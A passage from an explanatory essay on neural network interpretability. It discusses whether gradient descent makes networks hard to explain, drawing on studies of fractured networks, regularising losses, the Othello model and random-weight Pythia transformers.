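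They also pruned networks by repeatedly removing units whose activity closely resembled that of another unit in the same layer, then retraining the rest. In one case this reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its units visibly more symmetric. To score a network, they changed one nonzero weight at a time and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed its subject, for example a skull. The score is the share of these weights for which it did. Three standard pruning methods, compared at the same number of weights, scored 0 on every picture, while the new method always scored above 0. The score also peaked at a particular number of layers, which differed between pictures. However, the score measures how robust a picture is to changes in the weights, not whether an expert can explain the network that produces it.

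Do and colleagues argue that wide networks have many more fractured solutions than orderly ones, so training is more likely to find a fractured one. For a function made of two reusable parts in a three-layer network, their formula gives an upper bound on the orderly share of solutions of 4.7% with four units per layer and 1.4% with eight. The formula works better as a rough count of possible wirings than as a probability, because their definition of an orderly solution requires some weights to be exactly zero, and such solutions have no volume in the space of continuous weights.

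Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, whose authors include two of Kumar's co-authors, changed the loss instead:

total loss = error on the task + λ · error in compressing the units' activity

A second network is trained to compress each unit's activity and then restore it. In one version, a unit's activity at all 65,536 pixels of a picture must pass through a layer of only two units. The second network restores simple patterns much better than irregular ones, so the added term rewards units with simple patterns. The butterfly networks trained this way looked much more regular inside than one trained on the picture alone.

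They also applied the method to a transformer that learned division modulo 97, which began to solve new problems after about a twelfth of the usual number of steps. But regular patterns also emerged gradually without the added term, in a transformer trained with only a standard penalty on large weights. So gradient descent can produce fairly orderly networks when the loss or the layout favours order, and sometimes with only that standard penalty.

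### When a fractured network is still readable

A fractured network isn't necessarily inference-opaque. Anyone can explain the formula with separate weights for left and right, although the explanation has two parts instead of one. Fracture becomes a serious problem when the explanation has thousands of parts.

Kumar and colleagues mention a transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Other researchers found that it tracks the board with many narrow rules, such as one that applies only if the last move was on A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied. Each rule is easy to read, but explaining how the network works requires listing a great many of them. A person would use a few general rules for the whole board.

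Fracture can thus make the shortest explanation of a network longer. Kumar and colleagues suggest that fracture may partly explain why researchers find large models hard to understand. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether experts could explain the evolved skull network better than the trained one.

### Random weights

If training makes networks hard to interpret, networks with random weights should be easier to interpret. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained and random versions of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some copies, they replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features in each copy, and tested a language model's descriptions of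 those features much as Korznikov and colleagues tested descriptions of units.

The descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones, especially in the larger models. They were almost useless only in a control where every occurrence of a word got a new random code. But most features in random networks responded to one or a few words, even in late layers, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular words from layer to layer.

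A likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about which word it received. An autoencoder can recover this information, so a description like "the word 'river'" scores well. Heap and colleagues conclude that high scores don't guarantee that researchers have found anything the network learned. A useful test would therefore be to score Korznikov and colleagues' sparse transformer with random weights and the same limit on active units.

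A random network with billions of weights is inference-opaque without any training, even though its predictions are useless, so the result doesn't show that random networks are transparent. An expert can say that a feature stands for "river", but can't explain why the network gives one next word a higher probability than another, except by going through the weights.

### Readable networks from gradient descent

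Gradient descent isn't sufficient for inference-opacity, because some of the networks it produces are readable. The XOR network is an example if gradient descent sets its output weights. The modular-addition network is a stronger example because gradient descent set all of its parameters. Gradient descent isn't necessary for inference-opacity either, since random networks and the Rule 30 classifier are inference-opaque without it.

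Gradient descent probably contributes to the opacity of many large networks. An ordinary loss function measures only errors in the output, so a network that draws each half of a skull separately scores as well as one that uses the same mechanism for both. If the network has plenty of spare units, gradient descent can easily produce separate mechanisms. In Mackie's terms, gradient descent would be one part of a sufficient combination, along with a large network and a loss that doesn't depend on the network's internal organisation. Evolution towards a fixed target might play the same role in a similar combination, so engineers who want more readable networks may gain more from changing the loss or the wiring than from giving up gradient descent.
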